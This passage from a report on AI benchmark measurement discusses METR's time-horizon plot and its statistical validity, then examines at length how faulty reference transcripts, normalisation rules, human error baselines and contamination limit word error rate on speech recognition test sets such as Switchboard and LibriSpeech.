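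METR published a new version of its time horizon plot on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks of about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

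The lengths of the new tasks are estimates, so the top of the scale probably depends more on expert judgement and less on timed attempts. The exponential trend also applies only to tasks with checkable answers, so a single number can't represent performance on both these tasks and tasks without such answers. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

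### Does every doubling count the same?

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. They reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, replacing log₂(t) in METR's formula with a curve f(log₂ t) that can take any rising shape. The data then determine how human time translates into difficulty.

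The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take a few minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In this range, a large rise in the horizon can reflect a small improvement in the system.

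Nguyen and Fithian's method predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For most individual systems, the difference was too small to be sure of.

The analysis also estimates ability in the units of item response theory, without converting it to human time. After one rescaling, these estimates match METR's published horizons almost exactly on a logarithmic axis (R² = 0.996), and more closely than they match Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons. METR's graph therefore represents the systems' ability on its tasks well, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

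The ability estimates show nearly the same rise as METR's graph, which is evidence against blaming the flat stretch for the acceleration. But the analysis assumes that all tasks discriminate equally sharply, which the critic disputes, so it doesn't rule out that the join between short and long tasks contributed. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason why the roughly straight relationship should continue beyond the 30 hours or so that the old tasks covered. If tasks of several days are little harder for AI than tasks of one day, horizons could rise sharply with little improvement in ability.

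### Linking school tests

Schools have long had a similar problem, because a test for eight-year-olds is far too easy for fourteen-year-olds. Testing agencies that want to follow pupils through school therefore give neighbouring year groups some of the same questions and use these to link the tests into one scale. This method, called vertical scaling, is the closest human counterpart to a joined scale of AI benchmarks.

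Whether children seem to learn less each year as they get older depends on the statistical model. The content of the tests also changes, for instance from arithmetic to algebra, so a year's gain at fourteen isn't in quite the same ability as a year's gain at eight. Even the choice of scale can change which pupil gains more. Suppose one pupil rises from 10 to 20 points and another from 40 to 48. The first has the larger gain, but squaring every score, which keeps the pupils in the same order, changes the gains to 300 and 704.

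Some educators have instead tied the scale to something outside the test. The Lexile Framework, which Nguyen and Fithian cite as a forerunner of the time horizon, relates pupils' reading ability to the difficulty of texts. A teacher can then use a pupil's score to choose a suitable book, but the framework doesn't show that equal steps in text difficulty take equal amounts of learning.

AI researchers have less data than a large testing agency, which can try hundreds of questions on thousands of pupils. But they can give new tests to earlier systems, whereas a school can't test pupils as they were years ago. An AI model from 2023 can take a test from 2026 if its developer has kept the model available. Running old models on new tests, and new models on old ones, would show whether a change in the tests produced the acceleration of 2024.

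### Claims that survive a change of scale

The same difficulty affects a prominent recent estimate of how fast AI capabilities are advancing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its central estimate as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

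Epoch AI's public index gives a rough comparison. In its September data, Anthropic's best score rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about 22 points a year from there to Claude Fable 5. That is a 1.7-fold increase in the rate, which is within METR's range. The rate for the best score across all companies increased only about 1.2-fold over a similar period. Both figures compare points in the 130s and 140s with points in the 150s and 160s. If the higher points represent smaller improvements, the acceleration is smaller or absent.

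An order-preserving change of scale can alter whether progress is "twice as fast", "steady" or "slowing down". It doesn't alter which system is ahead, when systems first reached a given level, or the delays between those dates. In the September data, the first Chinese model to pass o1's level appeared about seven months after o1, and the first to pass GPT-5's appeared eight months after GPT-5. Errors in the estimates could still move these dates by some months.

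Speeds can still be compared if both sides cover the same range of the scale. The overall record took 7.7 months to go from o1's level to GPT-5's, and the best Chinese models took 8.4 months to pass the same two levels. The overall record was slightly faster over that range on any scale that keeps the models in the same order, because both sides start and finish at the same levels.

Changes in the resources needed to reach a fixed score also don't depend on the scale. Relabelling AlexNet's accuracy doesn't change how much computing power a later design needs to match it. If that requirement had halved every two years at first and every year later on, efficiency gains at that level would have sped up, whatever scale was used for capability.

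## What limits word error rate on speech test sets

Word error rate is measured by counting the wrong words in a transcript, so it needs no statistical model or choice of unit. The count depends on a human-written reference transcript and on the rules for comparing the system's output with it. As speech systems have improved, faults in the references and quirks in the rules have come to cause a large share of the remaining errors.

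### The record

The standard Switchboard test comes from an evaluation NIST, the US standards agency, ran in 2000. One part, usually also called Switchboard, has about two hours of calls between strangers on a set topic. The other part, CallHome, has calls between friends and relatives. Each part contains roughly 21,000 words.

Telephone speech was very hard for early systems. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) gives word error rates of 43% for a strong system in 1995, 19.3% for Cambridge University's in 2000 and 15.2% for IBM's in 2004, though not all on the same recordings. Many groups then reached 12–14% with deep neural networks. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) traces the fall from 14% to IBM's 5.5%. Microsoft reached 5.1% later that year, according to Beaver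 in *AI Magazine* (2022). The 2021 figures come from *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021).

| System | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2015 | 8.0% | |
| IBM, 2016 | 6.6% | |
| Microsoft, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Microsoft, 2017 | 5.1% | |
| IBM, 2021 | 4.3% | 6.8% |

Between 2015 and early 2017, the error rate on Switchboard fell at a pace that would halve it about every three and a half years. Between IBM's 2017 and 2021 systems, the halving time was about 12 years on Switchboard and seven on CallHome. An error floor of similar size on both tests would produce this pattern, but so would many other things. The floor would slow the measured decline more on Switchboard because the error rate there is lower.

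LibriSpeech, the audiobook test, has a "clean" part and a harder part called "other". *Deep Speech 2* (2015), from Baidu, reports word error rates of 5.3% and 13.3% on them, down from 7.9% and 21.7% for Baidu's previous system. The best published word error rate on the clean part later fell to about 1.4%.

Most current comparisons average several test sets. The Open ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard uses eight for short English recordings, including both parts of LibriSpeech. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lists 86 systems as of 27 March 2026. The best, from Cohere Labs, had an average error of 5.42%, and the next three were within about 0.2 percentage points of it. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) reports a lower leading error rate of around 4.4%, with about 2% on read speech and 5–12% on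 spontaneous speech. If this figure is more recent and covers the same test sets, the best average error has fallen by nearly a fifth.

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a rival index, AA-WER. In February 2026, its *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) ranked ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 first with 2.3%, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 2.9% and Mistral's Voxtral Small with 3.0%. On the Open ASR Leaderboard a month later, Scribe v2 was seventh with 5.83%, and Voxtral Small was outside the top ten with 6.62%. The two indexes use different recordings, which explains some of the gap. They also differ in how carefully their transcripts were checked and in which mismatches they count as errors.

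### One utterance, five scores

Before scoring, evaluators usually pass both texts through a normaliser, a program that removes differences in form. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* gives the example of a reference that reads "Hello, I'm Dr. Smith. I have twenty-five patients today." The system's output is "hello i am doctor smith i have 25 patients today". Nobody would say that the system misheard anything, but the score depends on how many rules the normaliser applies:

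| Rules applied so far | Errors | Words in the reference | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 9 | 89% |
| Ignore capitals and punctuation, except the hyphen | 4 | 9 | 44% |
| Expand contractions ("I'm" to "I am") | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Spell out titles ("Dr" to "doctor") | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Write numbers as digits | 0 | 10 | 0% |

Expanding contractions changes the length of the reference as well as the number of errors, so normalisation affects both halves of the fraction.

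Most published scores use normalisation rules like those in the last row, but no list of rules is complete. Artificial Analysis started with the normaliser OpenAI wrote for its Whisper model and added rules for long numbers, times and British spellings. In April and May 2026 it added rules for phone numbers, fractions and file names, among other things. Each new rule can lower a system's error rate even if the system hasn't changed. Anyone who combines scores from different versions of the normaliser into one trend therefore counts some rule changes as progress, unless they also rescore the old outputs with the new version.

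Normalisers can also hide real mistakes by treating two forms as the same when the difference matters. Artificial Analysis tries to avoid this by still penalising a lost symbol in "$50" or "F-150". Such choices are mostly sensible, but two careful evaluators could make them differently.

### When the reference is wrong

A faulty reference transcript can add several word errors to a perfect system's score, whereas a wrong reference answer on a multiple-choice test affects only one item. Artificial Analysis found a 16-word reference in VoxPopuli, a test set of European Parliament speeches, that starts with "Mr President" although the speaker said "Thank you Mr President", and has "it is" where the speaker said "it's". A verbatim transcript gets two insertion errors for "thank you" and, if the normaliser doesn't expand contractions, two more errors for "it's". Its word error rate is then 25%,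 or 12.5% if the normaliser does expand them.

Another VoxPopuli reference, 23 words long, has "the AFET opinion" instead of "the opinion of AFET" (a parliamentary committee) and "third counties" instead of "third countries". The changed word order adds three errors and the typo adds one, so a perfect transcript would have a word error rate of 17%. If one utterance in ten had a reference like this and the rest were correct, the error floor would be about 1.7%. Estimating the floor therefore requires counting the word errors each fault causes, as well as the share of utterances with faults.

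A single mistake can also count as several errors. Harrington and colleagues found "summer's" transcribed as "some of us", which standard scoring treats as one substitution and two insertions. If "summer's" were the whole utterance, its word error rate would be 300%. Such cases average out over a large test set, but the floor formula for ordinary tests still applies only approximately.

Reference transcripts also contain mishearings. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) compares older transcripts of part of the Switchboard collection with a careful retranscription. About 5% of words differed, and roughly half of those differences were substitutions. Much of the rest involved words and word fragments that appeared in only one version. The 5% gives an idea of how much two careful transcripts of the same calls can differ, but it isn't the floor for the 2000 test, because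 these calls belong to the larger collection that researchers use for training.

Correcting a test set's transcripts doesn't necessarily lower every speaker's error rate. *Learnings from curating a trustworthy, well-annotated, and useful dataset* (2024) describes a collection of disordered English speech in which reviewers corrected many of the transcripts. Scoring against the corrected versions lowered the error for seven of nine speakers, by between 0.2 and 4.5 points. About 95% of the corrections concerned punctuation, capitalization and other matters of form, and fewer than 5% of utterances had a wrong word.

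### Rescoring Switchboard

The best measurement of the floor on word error rate in speech recognition comes from *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022). A professional linguist checked every reference transcript in the Switchboard part of the 2000 test. The linguist could consult transcripts from four human transcription services but not the output of any speech recognition system. This avoids the bias of checking only the answers that one system got wrong.

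Most of the corrections involved contractions. A script supplied with the test set had expanded every contraction in the references into separate words, regardless of what the speaker said. The linguist restored the form the speaker used, and chose the contraction where the recording was ambiguous.

Faria and colleagues then changed the scoring rules one at a time. The table shows three of their six systems: the IBM research system that had set the 4.3% record and two commercial services.

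| Scoring | IBM | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original references and rules | 4.63% | 8.25% | 11.10% |
| Newer official word lists | 4.39% | 8.05% | 10.86% |
| Corrected references | 2.72% | 5.65% | 8.65% |
| Either form of a contraction accepted | 2.63% | 5.51% | 8.41% |
| Hesitations ("um") removed from the output | 2.45% | 5.28% | 8.41% |
| Listeners' responses ("uh-huh") optional and removed | 2.37% | 5.08% | 7.55% |
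| Each side of a call scored as one piece | 2.30% | 5.01% | 6.42% |

Correcting the references lowered the word error rates of all six systems by 1.7 to 2.4 percentage points. This removed 38% of the error for IBM's research system, but only 15% for the weakest system, an older IBM product. With all the changes, the record fell from 4.63% to 2.30%, although the system's output stayed the same.

The published scores don't separate misheard words from contractions, so we can't tell how much of the floor came from each. Some of the 2.30% may not be real error, since one linguist's version can contain mistakes too.

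Faria and colleagues also report an error of 0.18%. A recogniser considers many possible wordings for each phrase, and this figure is the error left when someone who knows the reference picks the closest wording every time. The expected words were therefore nearly always among the candidates. This doesn't establish 0.18% as the lowest possible error, because the same procedure would also pick a wrong wording to match a wrong reference.

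### Fillers, repetitions and stutters

Some differences between transcripts aren't mistakes. *GigaSpeech* (2021), which describes a large collection of audiobooks, podcasts and videos, lists three things its transcribers often left out: fillers such as "um" and "you know", conjunctions, and repeated words. One speaker said "It's it's it's a great thing!" If the reference transcript keeps all six words, a system that leaves out the repetition makes two deletions and has a word error rate of 33%. If the reference is "It's a great thing!", a system that writes every spoken word makes two insertions and has a word error rate of 50%.

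Normalisers usually delete "um" and "uh" but leave repetitions alone. Four of the test sets on the Open ASR Leaderboard have references that keep some of these fillers and repetitions, while LibriSpeech's references omit them. A system deliberately trained to produce clean text is therefore penalised on some of the sets. Google's service in the table above never writes "uh-huh", and making such words optional lowered its error by 0.86 points, compared with 0.02 for IBM's.

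The choice of reference transcript matters most for people who stutter. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, scored 11 systems on 3,430 recordings against two references. The verbatim reference keeps every repetition, which a speech therapist may need. The intended reference includes only what the speaker meant to say, which suits dictation.

| System | Error, intended reference (rank) | Error, verbatim reference (rank) |
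|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | 13.9% (1) | 22.0% (2) |
| Whisper Large v3 | 16.1% (2) | 25.0% (3) |
| NVIDIA Transducer | 23.8% (3) | 28.3% (6) |
| NVIDIA CTC | 27.4% (5) | 17.2% (1) |

Replacing Canary with the CTC system doubles the error on one reference and cuts it by about a fifth on the other. Toyin and colleagues attribute this to Canary predicting each word partly from the words before it, which favours fluent sentences, while a CTC system relies more on the sound at each moment. The NVIDIA systems had mostly the same training data, which supports this explanation, although they differ in other ways too.

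Some of the measured error again comes from how words are written. The study's normaliser didn't convert numbers, so when Whisper wrote "20" for "twenty" in a three-word utterance, a third of the words counted as wrong. But better normalisation can't remove the main disagreement, because both reference transcripts are correct, and a system that matched one perfectly would still have errors on the other.

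### Words that listeners can't settle

Sometimes nobody can say what the right transcript is. Harrington and colleagues studied five-minute recordings of 13 young British men, made in a quiet room with good microphones. After three linguists had checked the transcripts in turn, 69 stretches remained unintelligible. The speech system produced words for 57 of them. The researchers excluded all 69 from their analysis. A test set that instead keeps a transcriber's guess in such places raises its error floor.

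Another weakness is that Harrington and colleagues made their reference transcript by correcting the system's own output. They point out that people who have read a transcript tend to hear what it says. Their measured error of around 10% may therefore be somewhat too low.

People and speech recognition systems both have difficulty with short, unstressed words. Saon and colleagues report that on CallHome, IBM's 2017 system made one of the two possible substitutions between "was" and "is" 21 times, and their best human transcriber made the same one 22 times. Some of these words may be inaudible, in which case no system could reliably get them right from the sound alone.

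### How accurately do people transcribe?

For many years researchers cited 4% as the human error rate on Switchboard. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced the figure to a "personal communication" and measured the rate themselves. Microsoft sent recordings to a commercial transcription company every week, and one week the researchers added the test recordings without comment. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the transcript. The transcribers' error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for Microsoft's system.

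Saon and colleagues doubted that people were that inaccurate. IBM's transcription supplier, Appen, assigned three experienced transcribers, who studied the guidelines for this kind of data and listened to each recording three or four times. A fourth, more senior transcriber then checked their work. The best of the three had word error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome.

| Transcriber | Switchboard | CallHome |
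|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's supplier | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Appen 1, before and after checking | 6.1%, 5.6% | 8.7%, 7.8% |
| Appen 2, before and after checking | 5.3%, 5.1% | 6.9%, 6.8% |
| Appen 3, before and after checking | 5.7%, 5.2% | 8.0%, 7.6% |

Microsoft measured the error rate of ordinary commercial transcription, while IBM measured the best of three careful attempts. Their results differ by less than a point on Switchboard but by much more on CallHome, where Saon and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to words that Microsoft's transcribers left out.

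Microsoft's claim of human parity on Switchboard was based on a difference of 0.1 points, or about 21 words. Even if every word were an independent trial, the standard error of each score would be about 0.16 points. The journal version, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2017), has a more cautious title and specifies that the human figure is for "commercial bulk transcription". In 2017, IBM's system beat neither of IBM's own human figures. In addition, 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appear in the training data, which helps a machine more than a person.

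### Why human error isn't the floor

A human error rate comes from comparing two people's transcripts. *Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews* (2022) treats one transcriber's text as the reference and another's as the attempt. If the two make mistakes on different words, the measured rate is roughly the sum of their error rates. A figure of 5% could mean 1% in the reference and 4% in the attempt, or the reverse. A perfect system would still score about 1% in the first case and 4% in the second, because only errors in the reference count against it.

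Speech recognition systems have scored well below the measured human error rate on LibriSpeech. For *Deep Speech 2*, Baidu paid crowd workers to transcribe the test recordings, usually in clips of about five seconds. Two workers transcribed each clip, and the researchers kept whichever transcript was closer to the reference. Even with this advantage, the human error rate was 5.8% on the clean part of the test set and 12.7% on the "other" part. Baidu's system had a lower error rate on the clean part, 5.3%, and later systems made about a quarter as many errors as the workers.

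The researchers put the error in the references at "rarely more than 1%", so most of the workers' errors were their own. They nevertheless suspected that a general system had little room to improve on clean read speech. The error rate has since fallen almost fourfold, to 1.4%. If 1% of the words in the references are wrong, and systems don't share those mistakes, most of the remaining error comes from the references and better systems can't remove it. If only 0.3% are wrong, most of it is the systems' own. The 2015 estimate is too rough to show which is true.

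Human accuracy also depends on how many people work together. In a small Mandarin test, a group of five got 4.0% of characters wrong, while a single transcriber got 9.7% wrong on a different sample.

Tüske and colleagues described their 4.3% on Switchboard as practically the limit of the benchmark. It was below the 5.1% measured for people, and they listed familiar speakers, settings tuned on the test itself, and an overestimate of human error as possible reasons. Hannun (2021), in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, called Switchboard and LibriSpeech saturated and predicted that papers reporting small gains on such tests would die out. A year later, the same IBM system scored 2.30% under the corrected references and rules.

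People did much worse than that on the corrected references. The two more careful services that Faria and colleagues paid for scored 4.3% and 4.8%, even though the linguist could consult their transcripts, which should have helped the services. About 97% of the words they wrote were right, and many of their errors were omissions. IBM's system received the recordings already cut into utterances, so the comparison between people and machines isn't fair, but the results are good evidence that a human score can be well above the floor.

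### Cleaned transcripts

The most recent large correction was by Artificial Analysis, which manually revised the reference transcripts for its samples from VoxPopuli and from Earnings22, a set of company earnings calls, for its February 2026 index. The corrected transcripts keep repeated words and speakers' grammatical mistakes but leave out word fragments. The average word error rate fell by 3.5 percentage points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 on Earnings22.

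The announcement gives the size of the drop for some systems and the new score for others. Where it gives both, adding them yields an approximate old score:

| System and test set | Old error (implied) | New error |
|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Small, VoxPopuli | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Earnings22 | 11.3% | 4.4% |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B V3, Earnings22 | 12.3% | 4.9% |

The error rates of these three systems fell by between 60% and 72%. They are among the systems that gained most or scored best, so the typical drop is probably smaller. Still, a floor of several percentage points is large compared with the 1.7–1.8% that the leaders score on the cleaned VoxPopuli.

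One system, Google's Chirp 2, got 1.4 points worse on VoxPopuli. That can happen if a system repeats patterns in the old references, as some image classifiers repeat patterns in ImageNet's labels. The announcement doesn't say whether this is the reason.

Artificial Analysis gave up on a third set, the AMI meeting recordings, because correcting it would have required too many judgement calls. The Open ASR Leaderboard still includes AMI. It also takes its short English test sets from the collection described in *ESB* (2022), which left transcription errors in LibriSpeech and VoxPopuli uncorrected. This probably accounts for part of the gap between Scribe v2's two scores.

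Half of AA-WER now comes from new private recordings of people reading prompts aloud. The company reviewed about 1,300 recordings and kept 469, making sure the transcripts matched. The reference transcripts should be unusually good, but if the company was more likely to discard unclear recordings, the test is easier than everyday speech.

The gap between measured and real error can be larger still when the reference is a translation. Akeret (2026), in *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR*, tested a system that turns spoken Swiss German into written Standard German. Its measured error fell from 25.6% to 13.8% after Akeret discounted valid differences in tense, word order and spelling. The second figure is less firm because deciding which differences are valid takes judgement.

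### Text that systems have already read

Contamination pushes speech scores the other way. Akeret cites a 2025 study by Tseng and colleagues, which found two thirds of LibriSpeech's evaluation sentences in text used to train language models. This overlap is unsurprising because the sentences come from public-domain books. It matters more now because six of the ten best systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard in March 2026 produced their text with a language model.

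A model trained on a book's text can use it to fill in an unclear word in a recording of that book. It may also benefit from errors in the reference transcripts, which LibriSpeech takes from the books. If a reader skips or changes a word and nobody corrects the transcript, a model that outputs the printed sentence gets credit for a word that nobody spoke. Finding the test sentences in training data doesn't show how often this happens or how much it lowers word error rate.

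In an extreme case, Akeret trained Whisper directly on the Swiss German test set, which cut its word error rate from about 28.6% to 13.9%, below the 17.1–17.5% of earlier published systems. Another model trained the same way reached 3.9%. Akeret concludes that the test mainly rewards matching the conventions of the reference transcripts. The experiment can't separate this from memorisation, because a model trained on the test answers learns both the conventions and the answers themselves.

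Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out contamination. They look for systems that do suspiciously well on a single test set, and they include a set whose licence forbids commercial use, which may discourage companies from training on it.

### Outside the test sets

Low error rates on familiar test sets had already led to overconfidence by 2020. In *WER we are and WER we think we are*, Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020) tested three commercial systems on 50 real call-centre conversations about subjects such as insurance and travel bookings. Word error rates were 16.5–19.2% on these calls and 10.2–11.6% on Switchboard, where the best research results of the time were about half as high.

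Part of that difference came from the test conditions. Research systems usually received recordings already cut into utterances, and their developers could tune them to the vocabulary of the test. The commercial systems had to find the speech in five-minute recordings. Szymański and colleagues also used the official Switchboard references and scoring. Faria and colleagues later found that these added several percentage points to commercial systems' error rates. Nobody has published a comparable audit of the call-centre transcripts, so it is unknown what share of the errors on those calls came from the references.

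## Which corrections work for speech recognition

Each correction for image and language benchmarks depends on an assumption, and we can test most of these assumptions at least roughly against published speech results. Repairing the reference transcripts holds up best, but it requires the old systems or their saved output. Subtracting a floor works fairly well where someone has measured the floor. Changing the scale helps little, and joining several tests is difficult because systems rank differently on different kinds of speech.

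### Repairing the transcripts

The Switchboard audit shows that rescoring old systems matters as much for speech as for images. Faria and colleagues rescored six systems, including IBM's record-setting research system and an older IBM commercial service. The older service had 2.7 times the research system's error rate on the original references, and 4.2 times with the corrected references and rules.

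That comparison was possible only because IBM shared its system's output files, not just the total score. Faria and colleagues released the outputs they collected, so anyone can rescore those six systems under different rules. The Switchboard records from 1995 to 2017 can't be rescored unless the laboratories still have their files.

Keeping the systems themselves is even better, because researchers can then run them on new tests. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023) reran archived versions of Apple's speech recogniser, released between autumn 2017 and spring 2022, on recordings of 91 people who stutter. The word error rate fell from 29.5% to 19.9%, which implies a halving time of about eight years. The recordings, references and scoring rules were the same for every version. Collection of the recordings began in 2020, so the earliest versions can't have been trained on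 them.

Even this trend depends on how the reference transcripts are written. They contain what annotators thought each person meant to say, so a system that transcribes a repeated word is marked wrong. For the 41 participants in the second round of recordings, whose stutters were all moderate or severe, the researchers tried a program that deletes fillers and unlikely repetitions from the system's transcript. It cut the error rate from 25.4% to 18.1%, a 29% reduction with no improvement in recognition. Four and a half years of new versions achieved a reduction of 33% across all participants. Against a verbatim reference, deleting repetitions that people actually spoke would have raised the error rate. When a verbatim transcript and a transcript of the intended speech are both correct, it's best to publish a trend for each.

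Wirth and Peinl (2022), in *ASR in German*, looked for faults from the opposite direction. They ran six open recognisers on 14 German test sets, then listened to 2,000 clips that all six had got wrong and classified the causes:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Names, loanwords and English terms | 19.8% |
| Mistakes that change the meaning | 19.0% |
| Faulty reference transcript | 17.9% |
| Misspellings that keep the meaning | 12.0% |
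| Speech unclear even to human listeners | 11.1% |
| Differences of form, such as abbreviations | 9.4% |
| Cut-off or damaged recording | 7.9% |
| Words that sound alike | 2.9% |

Faulty references, unclear speech, differences of form and damaged recordings make up 46% of the total, and a better recogniser could do little about any of them. The share is probably much lower among all of a single system's errors, because this sample includes only clips that all six systems got wrong. A wrong reference usually makes all six fail, whereas many of their own mistakes differ, so the sample contains a disproportionate number of bad references.

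Wirth and Peinl also found systems that had learned the reference transcripts' mistakes. Some German transcripts in VoxPopuli, the European Parliament test set, begin with "Herr Präsident" (Mr President) although the speaker didn't say it. Recognisers trained on VoxPopuli added the phrase even to TED talks. On VoxPopuli's test recordings, a system can get credit for words that nobody spoke. Correcting the transcripts will therefore help some systems more than others.

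Sometimes the recordings need repair too. In Thorsten, a set of short German sentences from one speaker, many clips start and end too abruptly, a flaw that checking the transcripts alone would miss. When Wirth and Peinl added 0.3 seconds of silence at both ends, the error rate of a system called ContextNet fell from 9.2% to 3.4%, which took it from last place to first. QuartzNet, which had been first with 6.0%, improved only to 5.0% and dropped to fifth.

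### Subtracting a floor

If old outputs are missing, an analyst can subtract an estimated floor from the published scores. This assumes that faults in the references add about the same number of percentage points to every system's error rate. The assumption is roughly right on Switchboard, where correcting the references lowered error rates by 1.7 to 2.4 points for systems whose original rates ranged from about 4% to 12%.

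The next table applies both values to IBM's published scores of 8.0% in 2015, 5.5% in early 2017 and 4.3% in 2021:

| Points subtracted | Halving time, 2015–2017 | Halving time, 2017–2021 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 years | 11.7 years | 3.5-fold |
| 1.7 | 2.5 years | 7.6 years | 3.0-fold |
| 2.4 | 2.1 years | 5.9 years | 2.8-fold |

The faulty references made progress look slower in both periods, but most of the slowdown remains after the correction. The correction would remove it completely only if the floor were about 4.2%, almost the whole of the 2021 error. That would be possible only if most of the 2.3% error left after the audit and the rule changes also came from faulty references.

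The floor on LibriSpeech is unknown, so the same calculation there is only an illustration. Athena's *WER are we?*, a list of published results kept by the makers of a speech toolkit, includes scores for the harder part of LibriSpeech, called test-other. Its record falls from 12.73% in December 2015 to 7.64% in April 2018 and 5.8% in April 2019. It then falls to 5.0%, 4.9% and 4.1% in September, October and November 2019. (The 2015 figure, for Baidu's Deep Speech 2, is about half a point lower than the one quoted earlier, which makes little difference here.) With four assumed floors, the halving times are:

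| Assumed floor | Dec 2015 to Nov 2019 | Dec 2015 to Apr 2018 | Apr 2018 to Nov 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 29 months | 38 months | 21 months |
| 0.5 points | 27 months | 36 months | 19 months |
| 1.0 points | 24 months | 34 months | 17 months |
| 1.5 points | 22 months | 32 months | 15 months |

Raising the assumed floor from 0 to 1.5 points shortens the overall halving time by less than a quarter, and progress speeds up in the second period with any of these floors. Which systems are included affects the result more. The system that set the November 2019 record was also trained on 60,000 hours of untranscribed speech. Ending the series a month earlier, at 4.9%, lengthens the second period's halving time from 21 to 28 months with no floor.

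The assumed floor matters more as error rates fall. On the easier "clean" part of LibriSpeech, the record error rate fell from 5.3% in 2015 to about 1.4%. That is 1.9 halvings with no floor, 2.4 with a floor of 0.5 points and 3.4 with a floor of 1.0. A floor of 1.5 would be higher than the record. Baidu's rough estimate of the errors in the reference transcripts is consistent with all three results.

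The same problem will affect later results on test-other. Athena's LibriSpeech list ends in 2019, and *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2023) reports another gain in 2021 from methods that learn from large amounts of untranscribed speech. Researchers could settle the matter by measuring the floor. Test-other lasts about five hours, and *ESB* reports that it has 2,939 clips. One linguist checked the references for about two hours of Switchboard, so a full audit of test-other looks feasible.

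Estimating the floor by fitting a curve works much worse. If the true error halved at a constant rate, the three IBM scores imply a floor of about 4.2% on Switchboard, far more than the audit found. On test-other, no possible floor makes the rate constant, because the record fell faster and faster. The method treats every slowdown as evidence of a floor and can't detect a floor when progress accelerates.

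Two other corrections hardly apply to speech. Censored regression helps only with perfect scores, and even the best recognisers still make errors on every large test set. Judging which of two correct solutions came from the abler system doesn't work either, because two correct transcripts of the same sentence are usually identical.

### Counting errors on another scale

Word error rate can exceed 100%, which rules out ordinary log odds. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports that about 87% of recent papers at Interspeech, a leading speech conference, use word error rate. Two word-level measures that stay between 0 and 100% each appear in fewer than 1% of papers.

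For most trends, the logarithm of the error rate is enough, because it stays defined when the rate exceeds 100% and nearly matches log odds when errors are low. An analyst who needs a proportion can divide the errors by the errors plus the correct words. The earlier ferry example had eight correct words and three errors, so this measure gives 3/11, or 27%, instead of a word error rate of 30%. The log odds are then ln(8/3), and they stay defined however many words the system inserts, as long as it gets at least one word right and makes at least one error.

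Faria and colleagues suggest two other proportions. Precision is the share of words in a system's transcript that are correct, and recall is the share of words in the reference that the system got right. Precision doesn't count omitted words, and recall doesn't count added ones. Two human transcription services both had a precision of 97.3%, but their word error rates were 4.8% and 13.0% because the second left out many more words. A trend in precision alone would therefore not show progress in reducing omissions.

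The share of utterances transcribed without any errors is also a proportion, and ordinary item response theory can use it. But it's very sensitive to errors in the references. If 1% of the reference words are wrong and the errors are scattered, 18% of 20-word utterances contain at least one. A perfect system would then score only 82%, whereas its word error rate would be 1%. The measure also depends on utterance length. A system that gets each word right 98% of the time, independently, would transcribe 82% of ten-word utterances perfectly but only 55% of thirty-word ones.

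For voice commands, researchers can measure the intent error rate, which is how often the assistant would do the wrong thing. In the Apple study, people with a severe stutter had a word error rate of 49.2% but an intent error rate of 18.4%. For the second group of participants, adjusting the recogniser's settings and deleting repetitions cut the word error rate by a factor of 2.6, but the intent error rate by only 1.9. The intent error rate may be the better guide to usefulness because harmless differences in wording affect it less. However, it depends on the program that interprets the commands, and it doesn't suit dictation or meetings.

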